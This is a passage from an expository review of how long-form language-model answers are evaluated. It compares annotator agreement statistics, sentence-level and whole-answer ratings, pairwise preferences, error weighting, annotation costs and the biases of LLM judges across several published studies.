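The physicians' answers rose from last place for correctness to first when annotators rated single sentences instead of whole answers. Bologna and colleagues think the annotators had marked the whole answers down because they were short and plain. Length alone can't explain the low marks, because GPT-4's whole answers scored 0.14 higher than the physicians' and were only 17% longer, while Llama's were 37% longer than GPT-4's and scored only 0.01 higher. The models' style may have mattered more. The annotators may also have counted missing information against the correctness of a whole answer, which they couldn't easily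 do for a single sentence. Answer B could lose marks in the same way, although all five of its sentences are true.

Sentence ratings can also miss contradictions between sentences, as Bologna and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two sentences about a dose can each be acceptable but contradict each other. The physicians' score of 0.99 therefore shows that annotators found almost nothing wrong in the sentences they rated, but not that the answers were safe to follow.

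#### Three sentences instead of six

Rating sentences took about twice as long as rating whole answers, so the team tested whether three sentences per answer would be enough. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six. For correctness and risks, the annotators' scores also varied less than their whole-answer ratings did.

The correlation is inflated because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, it would be about 0.71, the square root of one half. Three sentences are also too few to judge a single answer with rare errors. Answer A has two false sentences out of eight, and a random sample of three would miss both 36% of the time, compared with 4% for a sample of six. This matters less when researchers only want an average over hundreds of answers.

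### What agreement figures count

Chance-corrected measures of agreement share one formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

They differ in what they expect from luck. Randolph's kappa assumes that annotators who mark at random would use every label equally often. With k labels, they would agree 1/k of the time, which is 50% for two labels and 33% for three. Cohen's kappa uses the labels that two annotators actually gave. If the first calls a share p of the sentences false and the second calls a share q false, then

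agreement expected by luck = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Fleiss' kappa pools all annotators' labels to calculate how common each label is. Krippendorff's alpha does much the same, but also adjusts for small samples and allows for missing labels.

The choice of agreement measure matters most when errors are rare. If two annotators read the same 100 sentences and each marks five as false, but only two sentences are marked by both, they agree on 94% of all the sentences but on only two of the eight that either of them marked.

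| | Second annotator: false | Second annotator: true |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: false** | 2 | 3 |
| **First annotator: true** | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 of the 100 sentences. From there, the measures go separate ways:

- Randolph's kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88.
- For Cohen's kappa, luck gives 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.
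- Agreement on the false sentences is twice the number of shared marks divided by all the marks, or 2 × 2 / (5 + 5) = 0.40.

Most of the 0.88 comes from the 92 sentences in which neither annotator saw a problem. The annotators disagree on six of the other eight, which are the sentences that matter to a developer who wants a list of errors to fix.

Cohen's kappa can mislead in the other direction. If two annotators each mark one sentence out of 100 and pick different ones, they agree on 98% of the sentences, but their kappa is −0.01. If they had picked the same sentence, their kappa would have been 1. Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa because they consider it better than Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha at capturing agreement among experts. That choice is defensible when nearly every answer is good, but Randolph's kappa is sensitive to how many errors the answers contain.

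### Could rare errors explain the physicians' agreement?

The physicians found very few incorrect sentences, so their high agreement could have the same cause as the 0.88 in the example. The average scores allow a rough check. If a correctness score of 0.98 means that physicians judged 98% of GPT-4's answers correct, two physicians who judged them at random at that rate would agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or 96%, of them. The same calculation gives 87% for Llama's answers and 98% for the physicians' answers, an average of 94% across the three. With two labels, that average corresponds to a Randolph's kappa of 0.87.

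| | Kappa from luck alone | Kappa in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, whole answers | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Correctness, sentences | 0.87 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance, whole answers | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Relevance, sentences | 0.22 | 0.29 to 0.32 |

Chance alone would produce almost the same pattern as the study found, including the fall in agreement on relevance. When the physicians judged sentences, they found fewer faults in correctness and more in relevance, which could account for both differences in kappa.

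The calculation depends on how the team computed the averages, and it assumes that no physician chose "neutral" for a whole answer. It doesn't work for risks, where it predicts a kappa of 0.58 for whole answers but the study found 0.24. Interpreting the correctness averages differently changes the numbers in the table, but chance agreement is still higher for the sentence ratings. Bologna and colleagues released the individual annotations, so anyone can calculate how often two physicians marked the same sentence as incorrect.

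This doesn't mean that the physicians marked at random. They may also have agreed more because they made fewer mistakes, if judging by sentence stopped them from marking correct answers down for being terse. But the kappas don't show that physicians who look for errors find the same ones, which a supporter of error annotation would want to know.

### Agreement when errors are common

Wu and colleagues had a better test of agreement, because the small language model they studied made many errors in its answers. Two workers independently marked each of 300 answers, and they usually agreed on whether a given sentence or part of a sentence contained an error.

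The last column below shows annotator agreement corrected for chance. The correction uses the share of errors in the reward-model training data for the first two rows and in the collected feedback for the third.

| Judgement | Share with the error | Agreement | Corrected for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 48% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Sentence contains a factual error | 32% | 92% | 0.82 |
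| Answer is incomplete | 75% | 85% | 0.60 |

These figures are estimates. The 32% does not account for sentences whose only fault was irrelevance or something similar, so the true share of sentences with factual errors is lower. If it were 20%, the corrected figure would be 0.75, which is still good agreement. It would also be much better evidence for marking errors than the physicians' 0.88, because the workers had many errors to agree about. Agreement on completeness is slightly higher than agreement on irrelevance before the correction, but lower after it, because three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

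The workers could see the source passages and a human-written answer, which annotators of long answers often lack. The team had also chosen these 15 workers for the quality of their annotations in a test, after reviewing about 70 submissions. The results therefore show what trained people can do with the evidence in front of them, and apply less to experts who have to judge an answer on wages or baldness from their own knowledge.

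Agreement also depends on the type of error. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) studied systems that turn data into prose, for instance a table of measurements into a weather forecast. Three people marked errors in 240 texts and agreed strongly overall, both on single texts and on the systems' averages. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for incorrect facts, but low or even negative for statements that were misleading or that the data could neither confirm nor refute. A negative alpha means that the annotators agreed less than chance would predict.

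Song and colleagues blame subjectivity. Rarity can also push a coefficient below zero, as the example of the two stray marks shows, but Song's team sampled the data to represent the different types of error, so rarity is a less likely explanation. Their results suggest that a narrow question isn't enough to make annotators agree. Annotators can answer "Is this number in the table?" by checking the table, but they have to guess about the reader to answer "Would this mislead a reader?"

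### Agreement on preferences

Preference studies use a different mix of measures. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), included in the table, is a study in which four people compared short answers by a small chatbot. "Half credit" means that a comparison counts as half an agreement if only one side calls it a tie.

| Study | What annotators compared | Measure | Agreement |
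|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | ELI5 and history answers, by people or GPT-3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology, 0.65 in history |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | ELI5 answers, by people or GPT-4 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law, mean 0.36 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Research reports by six systems | Percentage | 55.0%, or 82.9% with more credit for ties |
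| Bansal and colleagues | Answers by one chatbot | Percentage, half credit | 62.7% |
| Nakano and colleagues | Answers by WebGPT and other long answers | Percentage, half credit | 73% |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The coefficients in the first two rows depend on how one-sided the preferences were. In the study by Sachdeva and colleagues, experts preferred GPT-4 86% of the time in economics and 75% of the time in biology. If preferences split the same way in the smaller set of pairs that several experts judged, the economists agreed on about 83% of the pairs and the biologists on about 76%. Yet the biologists have the higher alpha, 0.36 against 0.31, because more of the economists' agreement would be expected by chance.

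The agreement figures for these preferences and for the physicians' sentence ratings are not directly comparable because they were calculated with different formulas. By the same conversion, Sachdeva and colleagues' mean of 0.36 would have been about 0.59 under Randolph's kappa, which Bologna and colleagues used. Part of the gap between 0.36 for preferences and 0.88 for sentences therefore comes from the formulas rather than the annotation methods.

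Agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues found 55.0% agreement when they counted a comparison as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. They report that half credit for such cases raises the figure to 82.9%, but that can't be right as described. Even if all 45% of comparisons counted as disagreements had a tie on one side, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. Full credit could produce 82.9% if about 28% of all comparisons had a one-sided tie. Whatever the exact calculation, many of the disagreements were between "A is better" and "they are equally good", which is a much milder conflict than one between A and B.

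Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. If 70% of all experts would prefer Answer A to Answer B, two experts picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If 90% would prefer A, two will agree 82% of the time, so agreement can rise without any change in the experts or their instructions. When Hwang and colleagues limited their analysis to three systems of clearly different quality, agreement rose. They list other studies of research reports with agreement of 68% to 84%, and one with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, but most of these studies compared fewer systems. Xu and colleagues' experts also agreed more when comparing a popular human answer with a less popular one than when comparing a human answer with one by GPT-3.

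The samples are also small. Only about 15% of the pairs in Sachdeva and colleagues' study had judgements from several experts, or around 14 in physics. An alpha of 0.01 on 14 pairs is weak evidence that physicists can't agree on explanations, especially since the two physicists hired by Xu and colleagues reached 0.50.

#### The same annotators, asked both ways

Comparing the two methods within one study avoids some of these problems. Wu and colleagues say that their workers agreed more on each type of error than on pairwise preferences, and attribute this to more concrete definitions. The workers could call ties when comparing answers but had only two options for each error mark, so the percentages for the two tasks would include different amounts of chance agreement.

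Sachdeva and colleagues also asked annotators about answers that a language model had rewritten to fill in missing information. The annotators agreed strongly that the rewritten answers were comprehensive, but only weakly on whether they preferred them to the originals. Most of the disagreement over preference came from ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous and can have several correct answers. Supporters of narrow questions would expect more agreement on comprehensiveness than on preference, but if nearly all the rewritten answers were comprehensive, annotators could also have agreed on that without looking closely.

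### Ratings that contradict rankings

CQA-EVAL compared sentence-level ratings with whole-answer ratings, so its results bear on pairwise preference only if ratings and preferences largely agree. Bansal and colleagues tested this by asking people to rate answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to compare the same answers in pairs. Annotators had the same instructions for both tasks: consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and use their own judgement. If the two methods agree, annotators should prefer an answer rated 5 to one rated 4.

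In 58% of 500 comparisons, it didn't match. For GPT-3.5, which did both tasks as well, the figure was 59.4%.

The 58% includes every case where one method gave a tie and the other didn't, so it isn't the rate at which people reversed their verdicts. Bansal and colleagues' ratings must have produced many ties, since about 80% were above 4 and a large share were a perfect 7. When two answers both get a 7, any preference between them counts as a mismatch. Annotators also saw the mismatched pairs as closer in quality.

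Some of the mismatch would remain even if both tasks had used comparisons. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit for ties. Under the stricter rule, at least 37% of those comparisons would have been mismatches. The extra disagreement between ratings and rankings is therefore at most about 21 percentage points, and possibly much less.

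The examples that Bansal and colleagues read suggest that some of the mismatch between ratings and pairwise choices is real. Annotators sometimes gave the higher rating to the answer with more information, but chose the more accurate one when they saw both together. The same could happen with the mountain answers. Read alone, Answer A might get a 6 for its useful detail and Answer B a 5. When the two are side by side, B may make the annotator doubt A's boiling point and choose B instead.

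The choice of task can also affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of the chatbot, one tuned on ratings and the other on rankings. When people compared answers, the rankings version led the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings version led it by 5.3. When people rated answers instead, the rankings version led by 4 points and the ratings version by 5. That one-point difference is too small to show a reversal, but the rankings version no longer had a large advantage over the ratings version.

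The physicians' agreement of 0.74 on whole answers doesn't show how far they would agree on preferences. They might have agreed more if they had chosen between two answers, or less, since many pairs of good answers are hard to tell apart. Finding out would require a third arm in which the same physicians compared the same answers in pairs.

### Mistakes and differences in values

Low agreement can mean that annotators are making mistakes, which is a fault in the method, or that they want different things, which is a finding about readers. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement among their experts to different values. Sachdeva and colleagues also insist that disagreement isn't a failure, but their reason is that errors are hard to identify, which affects the answer an expert prefers. That explanation leaves more room for mistakes, because an expert who misses an error may choose differently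 from one who finds it.

Hwang and colleagues offer some evidence that experts value different things. They compared each expert's preferences with that expert's ratings of relevance, coverage and citations. One expert's preferences most closely followed relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and how well citations supported the claims. But each expert compared at most 30 pairs of reports in this part of the study, and the experts chose or wrote their own questions, so the differences could also come from chance or from the questions.

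Asking the same person twice is a cleaner test. An annotator who gives a different verdict the second time doesn't have a firm view, whatever the reason. Bologna and colleagues had each physician judge six answers again at the end of the study. For whole-answer ratings, their consistency compares with their agreement with colleagues as follows, with the kappas converted back into percentages:

| | Same physician, asked twice | Different physicians |
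|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 97% | 83% |
| Relevance | 86% | 81% |
| Communicating risks | 47% | 49% to 62% |

On correctness, physicians stuck to their own verdicts more often than they matched each other's, as one would expect if they had settled but different standards. On risks, they agreed with themselves no more often than with their colleagues. That doesn't look like six physicians with six philosophies of risk. It looks more like a question they couldn't answer consistently. (The range in the last row reflects uncertainty about whether the kappa of 0.24 refers to three labels or two.)

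The sentence ratings show how misleading a sample of only six answers can be. Physicians repeated their own sentence ratings for correctness only 86% of the time, although they had matched their colleagues on more than 90%. Consistent ratings also don't show whether annotators disagree because of their values or because one of them keeps making the same mistake. For example, an annotator who wrongly believes that ovens run cooler in the mountains will accept the oven sentence every time.

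Researchers can tell those two apart by showing annotators the case against their verdict. Huang and colleagues confirmed their PhD students' mistakes this way. Hwang and colleagues tried something similar with experts who had disagreed with a language model about whether a passage was relevant. Each expert saw the model's reasons and could keep the original verdict, switch, or accept both as reasonable. Experts kept their own verdict and rejected the model's only 15% to 17% of the time. Those judging questions near their field switched more often, while those judging questions they had written themselves more often called the difference subjective.

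Both kinds of disagreement therefore occur, even when the only judgment is whether a passage is relevant. The experts who knew most about a question were less likely to decide that they had made a mistake, perhaps because they knew better what they had wanted from the answer. Experts may also have sometimes switched out of deference to a confident explanation, since they saw the model's reasons but nobody else's.

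For risks, Bologna and colleagues suggest giving annotators a checklist, like the list of required points for the mountain question. Without one, a physician must think of the risks an answer should have mentioned, and may think of different ones on different days. Disagreements about which risks matter would instead come up when someone writes the checklist, and other physicians could see and debate them.

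## From single judgements to a ranking of systems

Hwang and colleagues argue that a team choosing between two systems should use overall preferences to rank them, while a team repairing one should judge each quality of its answers separately to find out what is wrong. If they are right, neither method is more reliable in general.

Their evidence comes from testing ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 200 real questions about computer science. A language model gives each research report four scores:

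- answer recall, the share of required points that the report covers
- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

A report's overall score is the average of its four scores. To check these scores, five experts ranked reports by six systems, three reports at a time. Two experts judged each of the 200 sets, which contained 600 pairs of reports in total.

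### Six systems and 15 pairs

The team compared the benchmark's scores with the experts' preferences using Kendall's tau. Without ties, the formula is

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Two identical rankings have a tau of 1, and two unrelated ones a tau near 0.

| | All comparisons | Only where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| By system | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| By system, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
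| By single report | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The benchmark agreed moderately with the experts on systems but only weakly on single reports, as expected, since averaging over many questions reduces the effect of individual errors. The six systems form 15 pairs, and each pair was compared about 40 times. If the benchmark scores the experts' preferred system higher on only 60% of questions, and its errors are independent, it still has about a 90% chance of favouring that system on a majority of 41 questions.

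But 15 pairs are very few, and one swapped pair changes tau by 0.13. These are the final rankings:

| System | Experts | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 1 | 1 |
| ScholarQA-CS2-SFT | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Eleven of the 15 pairs of systems are in the same order as in the experts' ranking and four are reversed, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.47. A random order of the six systems would match the experts' order at least this well about 14% of the time. The published tau of 0.40 is impossible for 15 pairs without ties, so it may be an average over two halves of the questions.

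Three of the four reversed pairs involve Elicit, which the benchmark placed second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they edited all the reports into one format, which may have made Elicit's worse. In a follow-up study, researchers who checked single claims also often found Elicit's confusing. Whatever the cause, the disagreement about Elicit was systematic, so adding more questions would not have removed it. The figures are much better without Elicit, but they slightly overstate the benchmark's reliability, because a developer with a new system can't know in advance whether the benchmark will misjudge it in the same way.

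Rankings are also less certain when the systems are close in quality. The benchmark agreed with the experts' preference 83.7% of the time when comparing only the experts' top and bottom systems. For the top two systems, it agreed with them 43.4% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 55.3% of the time.

### Checking one quality at a time

In another part of the study, four experts each picked five questions close to their field. They flagged irrelevant passages, rated from 1 to 5 how well each report covered what they expected, and checked five to eight central claims against the citations. Then they ranked the reports. The rankings gave 60 pairs of reports, and the table shows how often the benchmark's scores agreed with the experts.

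| Benchmark score | Match with overall preference | Match with experts' judgement of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Overall score | 65.0% | 66.7% |

The answer-recall score had a tau of 0.00 with the experts' preferences and 0.49 with their ratings of coverage, so a test against preferences alone would have made it look useless. The most likely explanation is that coverage did not decide which report the experts preferred. In the mountain example, a good measure of completeness ranks Answer A above Answer B. An expert may still prefer B for its accuracy, but that doesn't show that the measure is faulty.

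The real difference is probably smaller than the gap between 25.0% and 58.3%. In the larger set of 600 pairs, the answer-recall score matched overall preferences 47.3% of the time. Citation precision didn't improve, perhaps because the experts and the benchmark had checked different claims. In the follow-up, 15 researchers judged 80 claims that the benchmark had also judged, and agreed with it on 75% of the citations.

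The team also asked five experts to write questions about topics they knew in depth. On these 75 pairs, the answer-recall score again matched the experts' preferences about 25% of the time and their recall ratings 60% of the time. But the overall benchmark score's agreement with their preferences fell from 65.0% to 57.3%, and tau fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's scores are closer to the judgements of a researcher from a neighbouring field than to those of someone who knows the topic. They recommend using researchers from neighbouring fields to predict what general users will think, and specialists to judge detailed content.

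That conclusion is plausible, but an eight-point drop between samples this small could easily be chance. The questions also differed, and another system, Falcon, had replaced Elicit. Removing Elicit had improved the match elsewhere, so the replacement probably doesn't explain the drop.

The division between ranking systems and diagnosing answers also leaves out a common case, ranking systems by a single quality. For example, no number of overall preferences can show which system makes fewer false claims. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, the physicians' answers moved from last to first for correctness when annotators judged single sentences. A team therefore has to decide which quality to rank systems by before choosing a method.

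### Turning marks into a score

To rank systems, evaluators must fit a model such as Bradley–Terry to preferences or apply a scoring rule to error marks. In the mountain example, averaging factuality and completeness with equal weights puts Answer A ahead by 0.875 to 0.833. If factuality counts double, Answer B leads by 0.889 to 0.833. The two answers tie when factuality counts a third more than completeness.

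Length can also change the result. Padded with eight more true claims, A beats B even when factuality counts double.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | A with eight more true claims | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Factuality and completeness count equally | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.833 |
| Factuality counts double | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| Number of false claims | 2 | 2 | 0 |
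| False claims plus missing points | 2 | 2 | 1 |

This trick doesn't work on the last two rules but, like any simple count, they penalize long answers. If two systems get 2% of their claims wrong, one that writes 50 claims per answer will average one error per answer, and one that writes five will average 0.1.

A separate relevance score helps if the padding is off topic. Hwang and colleagues included one because their first look at the reports suggested these systems strayed from the question more often than they made things up. But the relevance score is also a proportion, so relevant padding raises it while making false claims a smaller share of the answer.

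The completeness score depends on the list of required points. Suppose the list for the mountain question also required the rate at which the boiling point falls. B states it and A gets it wrong, so both answers would cover three points out of four. B would then win by 0.875 to 0.75 with equal weights.

Experts don't necessarily write the best lists. Hwang and colleagues had experts compare three lists for each of 25 questions: one written by human authors, one generated from a language model's own knowledge, and one pooled from points in several reports. The pooled lists won 70% of their comparisons and the human-written ones 28%. The experts judged partly by comprehensiveness, which favours long lists, so this result doesn't prove that every point on the pooled lists was necessary.

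### Where the weights come from

In their translation study, Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. The MQM standard recommends 10, but they chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems. This is a sensible statistical reason, but it doesn't show that a major error is five times as bad for a reader as a minor one.

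The choice of weights often doesn't matter. In both languages, the best human translation lost the fewest points for major errors and the fewest for minor ones, so it would come first whatever the weights. For Chinese, counting major and minor errors equally would still leave the two human translations first and the systems DiDi and Online-B last. The six systems in between would be within about 0.05 points of each other, and some would change places. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two systems only if each does better than the other on some type of error, as A and B do.

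Researchers can also estimate weights from people's overall ratings, as Kamoda and colleagues did. This replaces a researcher's opinion with evidence about readers. But if readers tend to miss false claims, those claims will get a low weight, even when annotators marked them correctly.

Fixed weights also don't make annotators equally strict. The strictest translator of the Chinese texts deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment, and the most lenient deducted 3.50. This 2.77-point gap is more than three times the 0.82-point gap between the best and worst machine systems. A system that happened to get the strict translators could have come last for that reason alone. Freitag and colleagues prevented this by having each translator mark all ten versions of the same documents. Although each mark applied to a single translation, ranking the systems fairly required the same people to judge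 all of them.

### One error fails the answer

Bologna and colleagues avoided weights by counting an answer as incorrect if any sentence in it is incorrect. This makes sense in medicine, where nine good sentences don't make up for one that recommends a dangerous dose. Under this rule, Answer A fails with or without padding, and Answer B passes.

The rule is hard on long answers. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that an answer passes is 0.98 raised to the number of claims:

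| Claims in the answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 13% |

A rule that fails an answer for a single error would fail nearly all research reports with hundreds of claims, so it couldn't rank the systems that wrote them. Bologna and colleagues limited this problem by rating at most six sentences per answer, but errors in the unrated sentences then don't affect whether the answer passes.

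The rule also treats all errors alike, so either the wrong boiling point or the claim about ovens is enough to fail Answer A. Teams that want to fail answers only for serious errors need severity ratings, which involve personal judgement.

### Marking errors side by side

Song and colleagues compared side-by-side error marking with the two methods it combines. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or just chose the better of two on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. The same three translators judged each text in all three ways.

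The texts were news segments from the 2023 WMT competition, 377 translated from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. For each language pair, the team formed five pairs of systems with about equal automatic scores. In the Chinese data, one translator marked far more errors than the others, and the team excluded all the segments this person annotated, which reduced the 377 to 220.

| | Errors, one text | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
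|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Time per translation, relative to the first column | 100% | about 120% | about 40% |

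The figures show agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they tied, so they can be compared across columns. Marking errors side by side produced the most agreement, but the gain was large only in German.

The mixed method had a much clearer effect on consistency. When two translations contained the same faulty words, translators who saw one text at a time often marked the fault in only one of them. They marked it in both 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German. When they saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. This matters for ranking because marking a shared fault in only one system's translation creates a false difference between the systems. Consistency also improved, though by less, between translations that the translators had not seen side by side.

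For Chinese, the translators also marked 3,027 major accuracy errors when they saw translations side by side, up from 2,120 when they saw them one at a time. Some of these were faults they had previously called problems of style or terminology. Many others were new, according to a check of 50 segments. For German, the number hardly changed.

#### How well plain choices ranked the systems

In nine of the ten pairs, the same system ranked higher under all three methods. In the tenth, from English to German, ONLINE-A ranked higher under both kinds of error marking, while ONLINE-Y ranked higher under plain choices by a margin that could be chance. Agreement was much lower for single segments, where any two methods gave the same result, counting ties, for only 55% to 64% of the segment pairs. As with the research reports, the order of systems was more stable than the individual judgements behind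 it.

Song and colleagues say that plain choices are limited in capturing subtle differences, because translators often call a tie. Their significance tests don't clearly support this. At the usual 5% threshold, plain choices separated eight of the ten pairs of systems, and each kind of error marking separated six. This result goes against Freitag and colleagues' suggestion that close systems call for detailed error marking.

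A significant difference between systems isn't necessarily correct, since translators may share a taste that has little to do with errors, and there was no independent answer key to check against. The researchers also took the marks on single texts from 2023 and collected the rest in 2024, after the translators had another year of practice. Still, the results are good evidence that a team that only wants to know which of two translation systems is better can simply ask translators which output they prefer.

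It is uncertain how much of this applies to long answers, because two answers to one question may share almost no words, unlike two translations of one sentence. Even in this study, consistency improved less when the translations were less similar. Answer B can help an annotator catch A's wrong boiling point, but not A's other error, because B doesn't mention ovens.

### What the time buys

Times from different studies are hard to compare because the studies use different texts, which range from a paragraph of news to a research report. Comparing tasks within each study is safer.

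| Study | Less detailed task | More detailed task |
|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Rank three reports: 45 to 50 minutes | Also judge each quality: 90 minutes |
| Bologna and colleagues | Rate a whole answer: 239 seconds | Rate six of its sentences: 460 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues | Compare all pairs of four answers: 6 minutes | Mark and correct one answer: 6 minutes |
| Song and colleagues | Choose between translations: 40% of the time for marking one text | Mark errors side by side: 120% |

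More detailed annotation cost roughly twice as much in the two studies in the upper rows, three times as much for translation, and four times as much per answer in the study by Wu and colleagues. Workers in the Wu study also corrected the answers they had marked, so marking alone would have cost less.

Detailed expert judgements are expensive. Hwang and colleagues paid experts an average of $31 an hour, so ranking one set of three reports cost about $25, while ranking the reports and judging their separate qualities cost about $47. Having two experts rank all 200 sets would cost around $10,000.

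*Error Span Annotation* (2024) tries to make error marking faster by dropping the error types. Translators marked error spans and their severity, then gave the segment an overall score. The median time per paragraph was 29 seconds, compared with 38 for full MQM marking. The average of each translator's median was 34 seconds, compared with 49. The time saved is useful, but developers lose the labels that distinguish a mistranslation from an awkward phrase. For long answers, the loss would be worse without a written explanation, because a highlighted sentence could be false, irrelevant or both.

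Reviewing existing error marks is only slightly faster than annotating from scratch, because annotators still have to read the text and look for errors that were missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a second pass took 12% less time than a first annotation for Chinese-to-English translations and 2% less for English-to-German.

Sampling sentences saves more time. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, rating three sentences per answer instead of six would roughly halve the time. The physicians in that study found rating sentences more demanding but less frustrating than rating whole answers, and were about equally confident in both kinds of rating.

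Freitag and colleagues simulated projects with 900 segment ratings and found that rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents ranked systems more accurately than rating longer stretches from fewer documents. Even so, they estimated that a ranking close to the one from their full data (an expected tau of 0.9) would need 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese. Long answers vary more in content than news translations do, so they may need more ratings.

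## Automatic judges and training rewards

Because expert judgements are expensive, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that either chooses between two answers or checks the claims in one. Developers also use automatic scores as rewards, training a model to produce answers that score higher. A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in evaluation, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates.

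Older automatic metrics are no longer competitive with LLM judges. Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them in 2023 and found that they agreed only weakly with experts' preferences.

### Predicting which answer people prefer

Jahan and colleagues tested three LLM judges on a sample of their 1.3 million preferences. Each judge read a question and two answers and predicted which answer people had preferred. For comparison, they also trained a logistic regression that used nine scores for each answer, such as completeness, grammar and factuality, instead of its text.

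| Judge | Matched people's choice |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on nine scores | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o, given definitions of the nine qualities | 69.8% |

The paper's error counts imply about 1,370 test pairs, so differences of about a point could be chance. A list of criteria therefore made almost no measurable difference to GPT-4o. All five may also be close to the limit of what anyone could predict from these data. About 70% of the sampled preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange scores, and even WebGPT's trained contractors agreed only 73% of the time.

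Language models produced the regression's scores for coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency, and coherence and completeness carry the most weight. This makes the regression more like an LLM judge working in nine steps than an alternative to one. Jahan and colleagues say that it is free of length bias, but a language model that gives long answers high marks for completeness would pass that bias on to the regression.

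In the regression predicting preferences, factuality has a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.59 for coherence and 0.41 for completeness. If all the scores entered the regression on the paper's common scale from 1 to 5, an answer with the top score for coherence would beat an otherwise equal answer with the bottom score 91% of the time. For factuality, the figure is 55%. The true effect of factuality is probably larger, because an automatic claim checker produced that score and its mistakes shrink the weight. Relevance has a negative weight, −0.31. Jahan and colleagues suspect that wordy answers score high on relevance but then lose. Alternatively, relevance and coherence scores may rise and fall together, which would make their separate weights hard to interpret.

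#### Length, order and consistency

When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Overall, it picked the longer answer in 77 more pairs than people did, or about 6% of all pairs. The excess was about 5% for Gemini and 2% for Llama.

The team tested for position bias by swapping the two answers. Accuracy rose by half a point for GPT-4o and fell by about two points for the other judges. This is a weak test, because a judge could reverse many verdicts after the swap and keep the same accuracy if it reversed equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The share of reversed verdicts would be more informative.

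The judges' preferences were also sometimes inconsistent. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but GPT-4o broke this rule 4.7% of the time, Llama 12.2% and Gemini 15.3%. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3% of its original value, and introducing misspellings lowered it by about 11%. Jahan and colleagues treat both drops as failures because the meaning stays the same, but a person might also reasonably mark down an answer full of misspellings.

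### More detailed instructions

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, tested judges that score one answer at a time. They had people rate 2,079 answers from seven language models for correctness and informativeness, then compared these ratings with automatic scores. GPT-4o judged the answers with brief instructions and with detailed ones. The paper calls the detailed version "fine-grained", but GPT-4o still rated whole answers and marked no errors.

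A judge can raise its pooled correlation in the paper by recognizing which systems are better overall. The table below instead averages correlations computed separately within each of the seven systems, which is a harder test.

| Score | ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | ANTIQUE (open-ended questions) | WikiEval (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
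| GPT-4o, detailed instructions | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

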